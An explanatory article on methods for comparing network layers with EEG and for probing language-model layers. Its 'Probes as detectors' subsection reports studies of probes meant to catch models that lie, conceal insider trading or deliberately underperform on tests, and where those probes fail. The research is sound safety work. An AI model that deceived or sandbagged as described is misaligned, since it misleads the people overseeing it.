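Instead of predicting the EEG, some researchers compare its structure with that of a layer. Yang and colleagues did this with eight similarity measures and 12 audio language models, which take in speech and process it with a language model. One of them, Ultravox, is built on a version of Llama with 32 layers. On EEG from 19 people listening to *The Old Man and the Sea*, its best layer was layer 1, layer 2 or layer 31, depending on the measure. (The researchers count from 0, so layer 31 is the last.)

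Layer 1 scored highest with representational similarity analysis (RSA), which correlates two sets of pairwise differences, as Luo and colleagues did with their speech clips. Here the differences were between moments in a sentence, and the researchers used Spearman correlation, which depends only on how the differences rank by size. Layer 2 scored highest with distance correlation, which can detect any kind of statistical dependence. Layer 31 scored highest with a nonlinear version of centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how similar the moments are to one another in the EEG and in the layer.

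Pearson and Spearman correlation can disagree on the same set of differences because only Pearson correlation uses their actual sizes.

| Pair of moments | EEG | Early layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 20 | 4 | 20 |
| **Spearman** | | **0.90** | **0.00** |
| **Pearson** | | **0.48** | **0.96** |

The early layer predicts the order of the brain responses almost correctly but misses the one large difference between them. The late layer captures that difference but reverses the order of the other responses. A researcher who scores only the order would therefore rank the early layer best, while one who uses only a measure dominated by the large difference would rank the late layer best.

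The three peaks for Ultravox may not reflect three different kinds of similarity. If a curve is nearly flat beyond the first few layers, a little noise can move its peak from layer 2 to layer 31. Scores also can't be compared directly across measures. Distance correlation reached 0.57 and Spearman RSA only 0.08, but distance correlation cannot be negative and tends to be well above zero for short, unrelated signals. The eight measures are not all independent, since the RV coefficient and linear CKA are the same formula under different names and give identical scores for every model.

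Yang and colleagues tested significance by shuffling the time points of one signal 500 times and recalculating the similarity each time. Shuffling also destroys that signal's autocorrelation, so two smooth signals can have a higher similarity than the shuffled versions even if they are unrelated. Nastase's review suggests alternatives for encoding models, such as rotating one signal in time or permuting it in blocks, which would also help here. Another check would be to compare the EEG for one sentence with the activations for another of similar length.

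The measures disagree, which is a reason to choose one in advance, based on the question. The prediction score is the obvious choice for someone who wants to know how well a hearing aid could predict EEG. Someone who claims that a layer and the brain organize speech alike should show that the ranking holds with several measures.

### Choosing the best layer on the test data

When a researcher scores 12 layers and reports the highest score, that score is probably too high. Suppose all 12 layers are equally good and each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.002. The highest score will be, on average, about 1.6 standard deviations, or 0.003, above the true value. With 48 layers, the gap grows to about 2.2 standard deviations. In the two-talker study, the difference between HuBERT's layers 5 and 12 was only 0.004.

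In practice the inflation is smaller, because all layers predict the same EEG and neighboring layers have similar activations, so their errors largely coincide. Hadidi and colleagues picked GPT2-XL's best layer on the test data, as the 2021 study had done. To keep the comparison fair, they also picked the best of up to 48 settings for their simple predictors on the same data. When they made these choices on separate validation data, the results were almost the same.

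That check concerns how high the best score is, but which layer is best can be less certain. With 17 listeners, a researcher could pick the best layer using 16 of them, score it on the remaining one, and repeat this for each listener. The average of these scores would be free of the selection bias. To see how stable the choice is, the researcher could draw new samples of 17 from the same listeners, with replacement, and pick the best layer each time. If the best layer varied between 2 and 9, the data would not support a claim that layer 5 is best.

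### Recovery tests

Each of these checks addresses a known problem, but a recovery test examines the whole method at once by applying it to a system for which the researcher already knows the correct answer. Lindsay (2022) argues in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* that artificial networks are well suited to this because researchers can observe every unit and change anything. The network only has to produce data that meet the method's assumptions, even if it doesn't work like a brain.

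Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, replaced the brain with an image-recognition network and tested whether standard methods could identify its architecture from six candidates. In most cases, the candidate with the correct architecture was a copy trained from different starting weights. The researchers used each candidate to predict 3,000 units in each layer of the "brain" and added no noise.

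The correct architecture scored highest for most layers, but a wrong one scored highest for several layers of three of the networks. In one case, linear regression identified a network with recurrent connections, which send signals back, although the "brain" had none. CKA identified the correct architecture every time, sometimes by a small margin. The methods distinguished the candidates better in deep layers than in early ones. If the same is true of speech networks, a claim about an early layer needs more evidence than one about a late layer.

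Avitan and Golan made the test harder by adding realistic noise. They used 4.5 million human judgments about which of three photographs was the odd one out, and proceeded as follows:

1. They fitted 20 vision networks to the human judgments, allowing each network a linear transformation of its activations.
2. They chose one fitted network and simulated new judgments from it, with as much inconsistency as people show.
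3. They fitted all 20 networks to the simulated judgments from scratch.
4. They checked whether the network that had produced the judgments predicted held-out ones best.

With a few thousand simulated judgments, the network that had generated the data ranked first less than 20% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. It ranked first less than half the time with 100,000 judgments and less than 80% of the time with 4.2 million. The improvement leveled off as data increased, so simple overfitting does not explain the errors. A version of CLIP often ranked first when another network had generated the data. Limiting all networks to 500 components did not help, and networks with higher effective dimensionality after the transformation were harder to identify.

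Restricting the transformation made the correct network easier to identify but made all the networks worse at predicting people's judgments. Avitan and Golan caution that their percentages may not apply to brain recordings, which are continuous and have many channels. Also, none of the candidate networks is a real brain, so a method that passes this test can still mislead.

Both studies tried to identify which network produced the data, not which layer. Earlier work by Kornblith and colleagues, which Avitan and Golan describe, comes closer to the question of layers. It compared networks trained from different starting weights and found that linear regression could not reliably match a layer in one network to the corresponding layer in another, whereas CKA could. The regression may have failed because of overfitting, since the study did not score it on held-out data.

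A recovery test for an EEG layer profile would be easy to run. The researcher takes the EEG predicted from one layer, such as layer 5, and adds real EEG from other trials as noise, so that the prediction explains about 0.3% of the variance, as in the two-talker study. The researcher then runs the full analysis on this simulated EEG, with the same splits, penalties and layers. Repeating this many times with each layer as the source shows how often each layer predicts the simulated EEG best when it is the source and when another layer is.

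Suppose layer 5 predicts the simulated EEG best in 50% of the simulations based on layer 5 and 40% of those based on layer 12. If layer 5 also predicts the real EEG best, that result favors layer 5 over layer 12 by only five to four. The researcher can also simulate EEG that contains only a response to loudness. If layer 5 usually predicts that EEG best, then ranking first on the real EEG is not evidence that the brain responds to anything in layer 5 besides loudness.

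When a method fails its recovery test, different stimuli may help more than additional data of the same kind. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) tests an automated search on a simulated zebrafish with a known neural circuit. The search found models that predicted held-out activity extremely well but failed on new kinds of stimuli because they relied on statistical shortcuts. Building knowledge of the circuit's structure into the search was enough to recover the mechanism.

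Malhotra and Bowers (2024), in *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, exposed a shortcut in how a network predicted recordings from monkeys that had looked at objects on random backgrounds. When they gave the network the same object on a different background, the variance it explained fell by more than half, so much of the original score had come from the background. A similar experiment with speech could give the network the same sentences read by a different speaker, with the words aligned in time to the recording that the listener heard. A layer should keep most of its score if it predicts EEG through the words, but lose much of it if it depends on the sound of the voice.

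## Probing each layer of a language model

Probing a language model for a property of its text, such as the tense of a verb, is easier in some ways than predicting EEG, because the labels contain little noise and the researcher can run the model on as many sentences as needed. But the best layer can still depend on details of the method, including which token's activations the probe uses.

### The procedure

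The researcher first has to decide what the probe is for. A probe meant to detect a language model's false answers can use any layer where it does so reliably. If the goal is to explain where the model computes a verb's tense, the researcher also has to rule out other explanations for the probe's accuracy at a layer.

The next step is to get labeled examples. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) used annotated texts in six languages to probe 25 models for two properties of words. One was inflection, such as plural or the past tense that "walked" and "jumped" share. The other was the lexeme, the dictionary word behind each form, which is the same for "walk" and "walked". Researchers can also make their own examples. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) produced ungrammatical sentences by inserting, deleting or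 shuffling words in 50,000 ordinary ones.

The training and test examples must not share anything that reveals the answer. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, probed for relations between two words, such as being opposites, and kept any word from appearing in both sets. Otherwise a probe could have memorized that "happy" usually occurs in pairs of opposites and scored well without detecting any relation.

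The researcher then chooses which tokens' activations to use. In GPT-style models, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. In the ungrammatical sentence "The key to the cabinets are on the table," the activations at "key" can't reflect the error, because the verb comes later. Wang and colleagues therefore used the last token of each sentence. Li and Subramani used the last piece of each word, and Diera and Scherp averaged over all tokens.

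The context around a word also affects how scores vary across layers. Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, predicted 58 properties of words, such as frequency and concreteness, from the layers of ten models. They collected the activations for each word on its own, within a question about its meaning, and as an average over 50 natural sentences. For words on their own, the scores varied more across layers and peaked later. With context, layers through much of the network reached 80 to 90% of the highest score. The method of collecting activations made about as much difference as the choice of model.

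Most studies probe the residual stream, but a researcher can learn what one layer adds to it by probing the output of that layer's attention or feed-forward step. In the middle layers, Li and Subramani identified the lexeme with roughly 60 to 90% accuracy from the residual stream but only 20 to 40% from the attention output.

For a property with two values, the usual probe is logistic regression, which turns a layer's activations h into a probability:

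probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Each layer gets its own probe. Training adjusts the probe's weights w and constant b but doesn't change the language model. Li and Subramani trained their linear probes with ridge regression, using the same formula as the EEG studies but with labels in place of voltages.

A probe's accuracy on held-out examples should be compared with a baseline. If 70% of the verbs are in the past tense, a probe that always predicts "past" will be right 70% of the time. Many studies report the AUC (also written AUROC), the probability that the probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking, whatever the share of positive examples.

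Finally, the researcher summarizes the profile, for example by its best layer or by an average depth.

### BERT and the classical pipeline

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced layer-by-layer probes for image-recognition networks and compared them to thermometers that measure the temperature at many places at once. In ResNet-50, which has 16 blocks of layers, the share of images that a probe misclassified fell almost steadily, from 99% at the input to 31% after the last block.

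These probes predicted the categories that the network had learned to output. The network's final step was a linear classifier, so training had pushed the last layers toward a form that a linear probe could use. Language models do not learn to output parts of speech or grammatical roles, so there is less reason to expect probes to predict those most accurately from the last layers.

Older language software often worked as a pipeline. It labeled each word's part of speech, then analyzed the sentence's grammar, then worked out who did what to whom. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) looked for the same order in BERT, a Google language model that learned largely by filling in masked words. The larger version of BERT has 24 layers.

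Tenney and colleagues did not simply train one probe per layer, because information about a phrase may lie in several layers and later layers may discard it. For each of eight tasks, they trained a probe on a weighted average of all the layers, and let training set the weights as well. If s_ℓ is the weight of layer ℓ and the weights add up to 1, then

center of gravity = Σ ℓ × s_ℓ  (for ℓ from 0 to the last layer)

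They also trained a series of probes with access to more and more layers, starting with only layer 0, the input embedding. If Δ_ℓ is the improvement in score from adding layer ℓ, then

expected layer = Σ (ℓ × Δ_ℓ) / Σ Δ_ℓ  (for ℓ from 1 to the last layer)

The center of gravity shows which layers a probe relies on when it can use all of them. The expected layer shows roughly how many layers the probe needs to get an example right, excluding examples it gets right at layer 0.

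For example, suppose a network has three layers after the embedding. If the weights of layers 0 to 3 are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the center of gravity is 0.2 + 0.6 + 1.2 = 2.0. If the probe's score rises from 0.80 to 0.88, 0.90 and 0.92 as it gains layers 1, 2 and 3, the improvements are 0.08, 0.02 and 0.02. The expected layer is then (0.08 + 0.04 + 0.06) / 0.12 = 1.5.

Tenney and colleagues reported that both measures put the tasks in the order of the pipeline: parts of speech, phrases, grammatical links between words, the roles of participants in an event, and finally which expressions refer to the same thing. But the measures differed on depth. For many tasks, the improvements were largest in layers 1 to 7, while the weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. The researchers suggest that a probe can guess the labels of many examples at early layers from shallow patterns. At layer 0, where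 it has no context, it already got 89% of parts of speech right.

The order is also only an average over many sentences. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs," the probes first labeled Toronto as a city. The label changed to an organization, the sports team, after the deeper layers had indicated that Toronto was the one getting "smoked." A later step of the pipeline apparently helped correct an earlier one.

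### The challenge to the pipeline

Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) tested this claim statistically in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* Across the eight tasks, the order of the pipeline had a correlation of 0.933 with the expected layer but only 0.319 with the center of gravity (p = 0.44). With so few tasks, the true value of the second correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.84, so the result does not support the pipeline but is only weak evidence against it.

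The correlation for the expected layer may also be high because improvements in tasks late in the pipeline are spread more evenly across all layers. A task that improves equally at each of 24 layers has an expected layer of 12.5, while one that improves equally at layers 1 to 3 and then stops has an expected layer of 2. Both start improving at layer 1, so the first task has a higher expected layer only because it keeps improving for longer. In Tenney and colleagues' results, the largest improvement came within the first four layers for every task, and at the first layer for six of the eight.

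The expected layer also gives odd results when adding a layer lowers the score, as adding BERT's last layers sometimes did. If the final score in the three-layer example were 0.89 instead of 0.92, the last improvement would be −0.01. The expected layer would fall from 1.5 to 1.0, even though the scores at layers 1 and 2 were the same. Niu and colleagues object to averaging layer numbers at all, because the numbers give only the order of the layers. The step from layer 1 to layer 2 may change the activations far more than the step from layer 11 to layer 12.

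For their own test, they built a probe that learns separate weights for every token and layer of each sentence, and trained it from 20 random starting points. The layer with the highest weight varied between sentences and between training runs. On average, surface properties such as sentence length came from lower layers, but syntax and semantics were hard to tell apart by layer. The rank correlation with the pipeline was 0.50 for all ten tasks and only 0.13 without the surface tasks.

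However, these tasks came from a different collection, in which the tense of the verb and the number of the subject are labeled semantic. A reviewer questioned those labels, and Niu and colleagues agreed that both properties are arguably grammatical. If so, we would not expect a clear separation, and we can conclude little from the result about the tasks in Tenney and colleagues' pipeline.

Researchers still disagree about whether language models process syntax before semantics. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) describes an "emergent consensus" that they do, and partially confirms it with geometric methods. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) cites Niu and colleagues as a reason to suspect that such layer effects are artifacts.

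*Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (2026) examined the geometry of activations in GPT-2, Qwen, Gemma and Llama models without using probes. In early layers, a geometric property of tokens correlated at up to 0.8 with whether they were function words, such as "the" or "of." This correlation weakened in deeper layers, but the study found only hints that the geometry reflects meaning instead in the late layers.

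Tikhomirova and Wulff also found a fairly consistent order across their ten models: word frequency was easiest to decode from early layers, and properties such as concreteness and emotional tone from later ones. Li and Subramani's inflection probes, however, worked at every depth. Together, these studies support a tendency for probe accuracy to peak earlier for surface properties than for meaning, but they don't support a sequence of separate stages in which each layer handles one kind of task.

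### How an average can hide a profile

Another common summary is the average layer number weighted by accuracy. Suppose a network has 12 layers, numbered 0 to 11, and a probe reaches an accuracy of 0.95 in each of the first six and 0.90 in each of the rest. The layer numbers add up to 15 in the first half and 51 in the second, so the weighted average is

(0.95 × 15 + 0.90 × 51) / (0.95 × 6 + 0.90 × 6) = 60.15 / 11.1 = 5.42

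If accuracy were the same at every layer, the accuracy-weighted average layer would be 5.5. The probes on early layers make half as many errors as those on late layers, but this moves the average by less than a tenth of a layer, because most of each layer's weight comes from the 0.90 accuracy that all layers share.

Diera and Scherp used this average, rescaled so that 0 is the first layer and 1 the last. It was near 0.5 for every relation in all three models, while the best layer varied. They take this as a sign that most of the information is in the middle layers. But a flat profile would also give 0.5, so the average cannot show this.

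Tikhomirova and Wulff avoid the problem by subtracting the lowest layer's score from every layer's score before averaging. In the example, this leaves weights of 0.05 for the first six layers and 0 for the rest, and the average becomes 2.5, the middle of the first half.

This version has weaknesses too. If every layer scored 0.900 except layer 11, which scored 0.901, the average would be 11, although the difference is probably noise. A single bad layer can also undo the correction. If layer 11 in the original example scored only 0.50, the average would rise from 2.5 to 4.84. Plotting every layer's accuracy with confidence intervals avoids both problems, and a researcher can then list the layers that score about as well as the best one.

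### What recent studies concluded from their profiles

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, found that probe accuracy peaked clearly in the late layers. They gave 800 additions of three-digit numbers to Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, and chose the problems so that about half of the model's answers were wrong. They probed at the equals sign, just before the answer, for the first digit the model was about to produce.

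A linear regression, which treats the digits as points along a line, failed at every layer. Probes that placed the digits on a circle or gave each digit its own set of weights improved with depth and leveled off at about 92% accuracy in the last four or five layers. A researcher who tried only the linear regression might have concluded that no layer contained the digit.

The same types of probes could recover the first digit of the correct sum with over 90% accuracy. Other probes could read each digit of the two numbers from layer 5 with 88 to 100% accuracy, so if the probes for the sum were doing the addition themselves, they should also have found it at early layers, but they did not. Sun and colleagues conclude that the late layers contain partial, noisy information about the correct answer, which the probes refine.

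They also note that the late improvement fits earlier research that attributes the calculation to the last feed-forward steps. The accuracy at each layer would not establish this alone, because it shows only where the information is available.

Diera and Scherp's profiles were much flatter. They trained probes to distinguish four relations from one another and from unrelated pairs, so guessing would be right about 20% of the time. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, the probe on the best layer identified opposites with 98% accuracy, compared with an average of 91% over all layers. For synonyms, the figures were 74% and 72%. They conclude that no layer specializes in these relations.

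One of their checks also shows that a high score at the best layer can be misleading. Reversing the two words, which changed the correct label from "more specific" to "more general," lowered accuracy in Llama from 89% to 65%. The probe had therefore relied partly on something other than the direction of the relation.

In their study of grammar, Wang and colleagues trained probes on six models using sentences with artificial errors. For each model, they picked the layer that did best on held-out sentences of the same kind, usually a middle layer, but did not try to explain why that layer was best. They then tested the probes on sentences that people had labeled, including sentences in other languages. For Swedish, the English-trained probe on Gemma 2 9B reached an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.66 for the probability that the model assigned to each sentence.

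The probes did worse than these probabilities at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones, which suggests that the probes respond to grammar and not just to anything unusual. Probes that used only about ten activations, selected from all layers, also worked well, and even random subsets had some success. The researchers conclude that the models distinguish grammatical sentences from merely likely ones to some extent, and that information about grammaticality is spread across most layers.

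Li and Subramani found that linear probes identified English inflection with 90 to 100% accuracy throughout the network, with no clear peak. Accuracy for the lexeme started at 80 to 100% and fell with depth. They suggest that models retain information about inflection but lose information about the identity of individual words as context accumulates. But they also point out that there are far more lexemes than inflections, so part of the difference could arise because lexemes are harder to classify. Probes also did almost as well when each word form had a random label, so the early peak for lexemes may mostly reflect memorized words.

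### Probes as detectors

A probe used to detect errors may only need the information to be available in the model's activations. Sun and colleagues applied their addition probes to the individual steps of math word problems, and the probes detected errors with over 80% accuracy. When the researchers had the model redo the flagged steps, it corrected up to 11% of the wrong ones and didn't introduce errors into any correct ones.

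Deception is harder to detect, partly because it takes many forms. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemma 2 9B to detect whether the model had been instructed to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person. A simple factual statement followed each instruction. The researchers left out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probes could not rely on whether it was true.

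They tried layers 20, 25 and 31 and chose layer 20 because the choice seemed to matter little. Across 2,000 probes, differences between instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUC and differences between layers for 2.7%. But they compared only three layers, so this does not show that an early layer would have worked as well.

On ten new datasets of deceptive and honest responses, the probe with the standard instructions averaged an AUC of 0.689. It reached 0.984 on a dataset in which the model was explicitly told to convince the user of something false. On another, in which the model lied under pressure about facts it knew, the probe scored 0.374, which is worse than guessing.

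Probes trained on examples from the same dataset as the test scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. Layer 20 therefore contained enough information to separate honest from deceptive responses in those nine. That information might not concern deception, though, because the two groups of responses within a dataset can also differ in wording or topic.

Natarajan and colleagues conclude that organizations should choose probes for the kind of deception they are worried about. The average AUC rose to 0.797 when the researchers picked the best of their specialized probes for each dataset, but they picked using results on the test data, so the gain is probably overestimated. A single probe they chose on separate examples reached 0.721.

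In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) investigated why deception probes fail on new data. They probed layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, where probes had transferred best between types of deception in an earlier study. A probe trained on role-playing scenarios had an AUC of 0.874 when the model denied insider trading in answer to a direct question, 0.706 when the model concealed the trading in a report, and 0.606 when it deliberately did badly on a test.

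They then searched for principal components of the layer's activations that would transfer better, guided by some labeled examples from the new datasets. With 8 to 15 components, a probe whose weights came only from the role-playing data reached 0.929 on the reports and 0.832 on the deliberate failures. So the layer contained a signal shared across the scenarios, but the original probe had given too much weight to features specific to role-playing. Having the information available at a layer is therefore not enough even for a detector, because the probe must also pick it out in a form that holds up on new data.

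The best layer can also change with the kind of lie. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) compared probes at 20% and 66% of the depth of Mistral Small 3.1, a 24-billion-parameter model. They had expected the deeper layer to do better. The table shows the AUC of their logistic regression probe.

| What the model lied about | 20% depth | 66% depth |
|---|---|---|
| Itself, when told to convince the user | 0.76 | 0.84 |
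| Knowing the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| The answer to a question, in a harmful context | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| Knowing how to do something hazardous | 0.14 | 0.13 |

An AUC of 0.14 means that the probe ranked the honest response as more deceptive in 86% of comparisons between an honest and a deceptive response. Reversing the probe's output would give an AUC of 0.86, so the activations did differ between the two kinds of response, but in the opposite direction from the training data. Someone who didn't know which kind of lie to expect could not tell when to reverse the output.

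The AUC also doesn't reflect the threshold at which a detector raises an alarm. On the harmful questions, the probe at 20% depth caught 96% of the lies at its standard threshold, but it must also have flagged at least a third of the honest responses. This follows from its AUC of 0.64, because a detector that catches 96% of lies and flags a fraction f of honest responses must have an AUC of at least 0.96 × (1 − f).

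A layer that works well for probing one model may not work well in another, even at the same fraction of total depth. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) probed seven models for signs that they were about to state something false. The best layer was at 9% of the depth in GPT-2 Small, 25% in Pythia-6.9B and 85% in Qwen2.5-7B. A developer who switches to a new model should therefore choose the layer again, using kinds of deception absent from both the training data and the final test.

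## Which confounds carry over from EEG to probes

Most confounds in EEG layer profiles come from the network, its input, or the way researchers split and score the data, so they also affect probes of language models. Confounds from the EEG recording do not carry over. Probes have two further problems: a probe can learn the labels by itself, and a label can stand for the wrong property.

### EEG prediction as a probe

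Predicting EEG from a layer's activations amounts to probing the network with voltage as the label. Ivanova and colleagues distinguish decoders, which predict features from activations, from encoders, which predict activations from features. The EEG regression is an encoding model of the brain but a decoder of the network, since it predicts voltage from the network's activations.

A decoder uses only the information in a layer that helps its prediction. If the brain responded only to loudness, a layer could predict EEG very well even if loudness accounted for 1% of the variance in its activations. To find out which features account for most of the variance in the activations, a researcher would reverse the regression and predict the activations from loudness, phonemes and words. Ivanova and colleagues recommend encoders for comparing sets of features, because two sets can be equally easy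 to decode while one explains far more of the activations.

A researcher who only wants to know whether the activations predict a property can use the most powerful probe available, but ranking layers makes sense only with a restricted probe.

| Confound | In EEG | In probes | Carries over? | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated input features | Loudness rises at word onsets | A word's identity suggests its part of speech | Yes | Measure what the layer adds to the simpler feature |
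| Dependent training and test items | Neighboring samples are alike | The same words or texts appear in both sets | Yes | Hold out whole recordings, words or texts |
| Dimensionality | Richer layers fit more signals | Richer layers fit more labelings | Yes | Vary the number of components |
| Overlap between neighboring layers | Later layers retain earlier results | Same | Yes | Fit joint models; probe each layer's own output |
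| Success of untrained networks | Random layers still follow the sound | Random layers still distinguish words | Yes | Run copies with random weights |
| Best-layer selection | The highest score is partly luck | Same, usually with less noise | Yes | Choose and score on separate data; repeat the training |
| Sensor noise | Limits every score | Absent, since activations are recorded exactly | No | Noise ceiling, for EEG only |
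| Mixing of brain sources | Each electrode sums many regions | Absent | No | Recordings that separate regions, for EEG only |
| Probe learns the task | Limited, since voltages don't repeat with each word | The probe memorizes a label for each word | Worse in probes | Control tasks, description length |
| Label names the wrong property | A voltage names no property | "Past tense" may stand for "news article" | New in probes | Test cases that separate the two properties |

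### Confounds from the network and the data

A layer can predict EEG responses to speech because it encodes loudness, even if the researcher is interested in words. Similarly, a probe of a language model can predict a word's part of speech from the word's identity alone, without using the rest of the sentence.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, measured how much BERT adds to word identity. They worked in bits of uncertainty about the label. If H(T | X) is the uncertainty about label T that remains once X is known, then

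gain = H(T | word vector) − H(T | BERT activations)

The word vectors came from fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. For English parts of speech, the initial uncertainty was 3.61 bits. FastText reduced it to 0.39 bits and BERT to 0.23, so BERT's gain over fastText was 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the initial uncertainty. For grammatical links between words, which depend more on context, the gain was 12%.

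This comparison does for labels what variance partitioning does for EEG, and limited data causes the same problem in both. BERT's activations also identify the word, so the true gain cannot be negative. But the estimated gain for parts of speech was negative in six of the eleven languages, because the probes could not extract all the information from the available examples.

Dependence between training and test items also takes a different form in text. In fMRI data from people reading passages, a shuffled split was enough to reverse the ranking of a language model's layers. Probing data have no slow brain signal shared between training and test items, but most words in a test text also occur in the training text, even when whole sentences are held out.

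A probe can memorize those words more easily when the layer has many dimensions. With 1,024 activations, a linear probe can fit any assignment of two labels to as many as 1,025 words, provided each word has a fixed vector and the vectors don't lie in a smaller space. When the same words appear in the test set, the probe scores well on the held-out examples because it has memorized the words' labels.

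Overlap between layers comes from the residual stream, so it is the same whether the label is a voltage or a verb tense.

A test set of tens of thousands of words makes choosing the best layer less risky, but the choice can still depend on the probe's random starting point. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, probed ELMo, a language model with a layer of word vectors and two layers above it that use context. Their probes predicted parts of speech for 56,684 test words. With one random starting point, layer 1 scored 97.48% and layer 2 scored 97.31%. With another, the ranking reversed, with scores of 97.38% and 97.48%. A penalized logistic regression avoids this variation because it has only one best set of weights.

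### New information or a new format

Because of the data processing inequality, a rise in linear accuracy need not mean that a later layer has new information. If I(T; h₁) is the information, in bits, that the activations of layer 1 contain about label T, and layer 2 receives nothing except h₁, then

I(T; h₂) ≤ I(T; h₁)

Probe accuracy can rise from one layer to the next only because the format of the information changes. Suppose layer 1 contains two numbers, a and b, each of which is 0 or 1 with equal chance. The label is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. A linear probe can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly. If layer 2 also contains a + b − 2ab, which equals the label, a linear probe on layer 2 gets all four right. Both layers contain one bit of information about the label.

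Here the change of format is a real computation, since layer 2 computes the label from its parts. But accuracy can also rise just because the scale changes. If layer 1 already contains the label as a very small number and layer 2 only multiplies it by ten, a probe with a penalty on large weights may still do better on layer 2, and the accuracy curve could look the same as when layer 2 computes the label.

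Pimentel and colleagues apply the inequality to BERT as a whole. If no two sentences produce the same activations, the activations for all the tokens contain exactly as much information about the sentence's grammar as the sentence itself. They conclude that searching the activations for new information is pointless and that researchers should instead define how easily a probe can extract what they contain.

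The inequality holds for all the tokens together, but it can fail for a probe that reads only one token position at each layer. The word "love" is the subject in "love is blind" and the object in "greed can blind love," and its vector alone cannot distinguish the two uses. Attention brings in information from the other words, so the activations at "love" can gain information about its role. A researcher can check where that information came from by giving a flexible probe every token at the earlier layer. If the probe predicts the role equally well there, the later layer moved or reformatted information that was already present.

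The same exception applies to speech networks, which use other slices of sound to represent each slice. HuBERT uses later slices as well as earlier ones, so unlike a loudness feature with only past lags, its activations at one moment can reflect words the listener has not heard yet.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Memorizing the training data helps a regression little on new stretches of EEG, because the same word does not evoke the same voltage each time. Most words do keep the same label, however, so a probe can do very well by memorizing them. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for such memorization.

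They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and relabeled the text accordingly. This is the control task. Its labels have nothing to do with grammar, so the probe can succeed only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label. For the phrases "dogs run" and "a long run," the labels could be:

| Word | Real label | Control label |
|---|---|---|
| dogs | noun | verb |
| run | verb | adjective |
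| a | determiner | noun |
| long | adjective | noun |
| run | noun | adjective |

Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A probe that gets all five real labels and four of five control labels right has a selectivity of 100 − 80 = 20 percentage points. A probe that gets four of five real labels and one of five control labels right has a selectivity of 80 − 20 = 60 points. The second probe is less accurate, but memorization explains less of its success.

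Each word has to keep the same random label wherever it appears. If a researcher randomized the label separately for each occurrence, no probe could do better than chance on held-out text, and the test would not detect memorization.

Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo and an untrained network that received ELMo's word vectors. The control accuracies in the table are their reported accuracies minus their selectivities.

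| Activations | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | Linear | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo layer 2 | Linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Untrained network | One hidden layer | 97.1% | 95.5% | 1.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| ELMo layer 2 | One hidden layer | 97.0% | 88.2% | 8.8 |

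On ELMo's layer 1, the probe with a hidden layer is only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one, but it can memorize random labels for most words. Hewitt and Liang reduced memorization by shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, which raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by 0.1 points. Dropout, the usual way to limit memorization in such probes, did not reliably help.

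ELMo's layer 1 has higher accuracy, but layer 2 has higher selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on layer 1 may rely more on word identity, which is easier to recover there. This weakens the case for layer 1, but it doesn't show that layer 2 represents parts of speech better. Layer 2's selectivity is 5.4 points higher only because its probes are worse at identifying words. Their accuracy is 6.0 points lower on the control task and 0.6 points lower on the real task.

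Researchers can adapt the control to other confounds. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning would help it solve a task when inserted into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control gave all activations at a position the same random label, and a second shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the second control, by an average of 0.284 AUC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they detected more than position.

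Pimentel and colleagues object that selectivity penalizes memorization, although knowing words is a large part of knowing a language. They also point out that the control task removes ambiguity by giving each word only one label, whereas "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text. A lookup table that returns each word's training label, or the most common label for words not seen in training, would do as well as possible on the control task.

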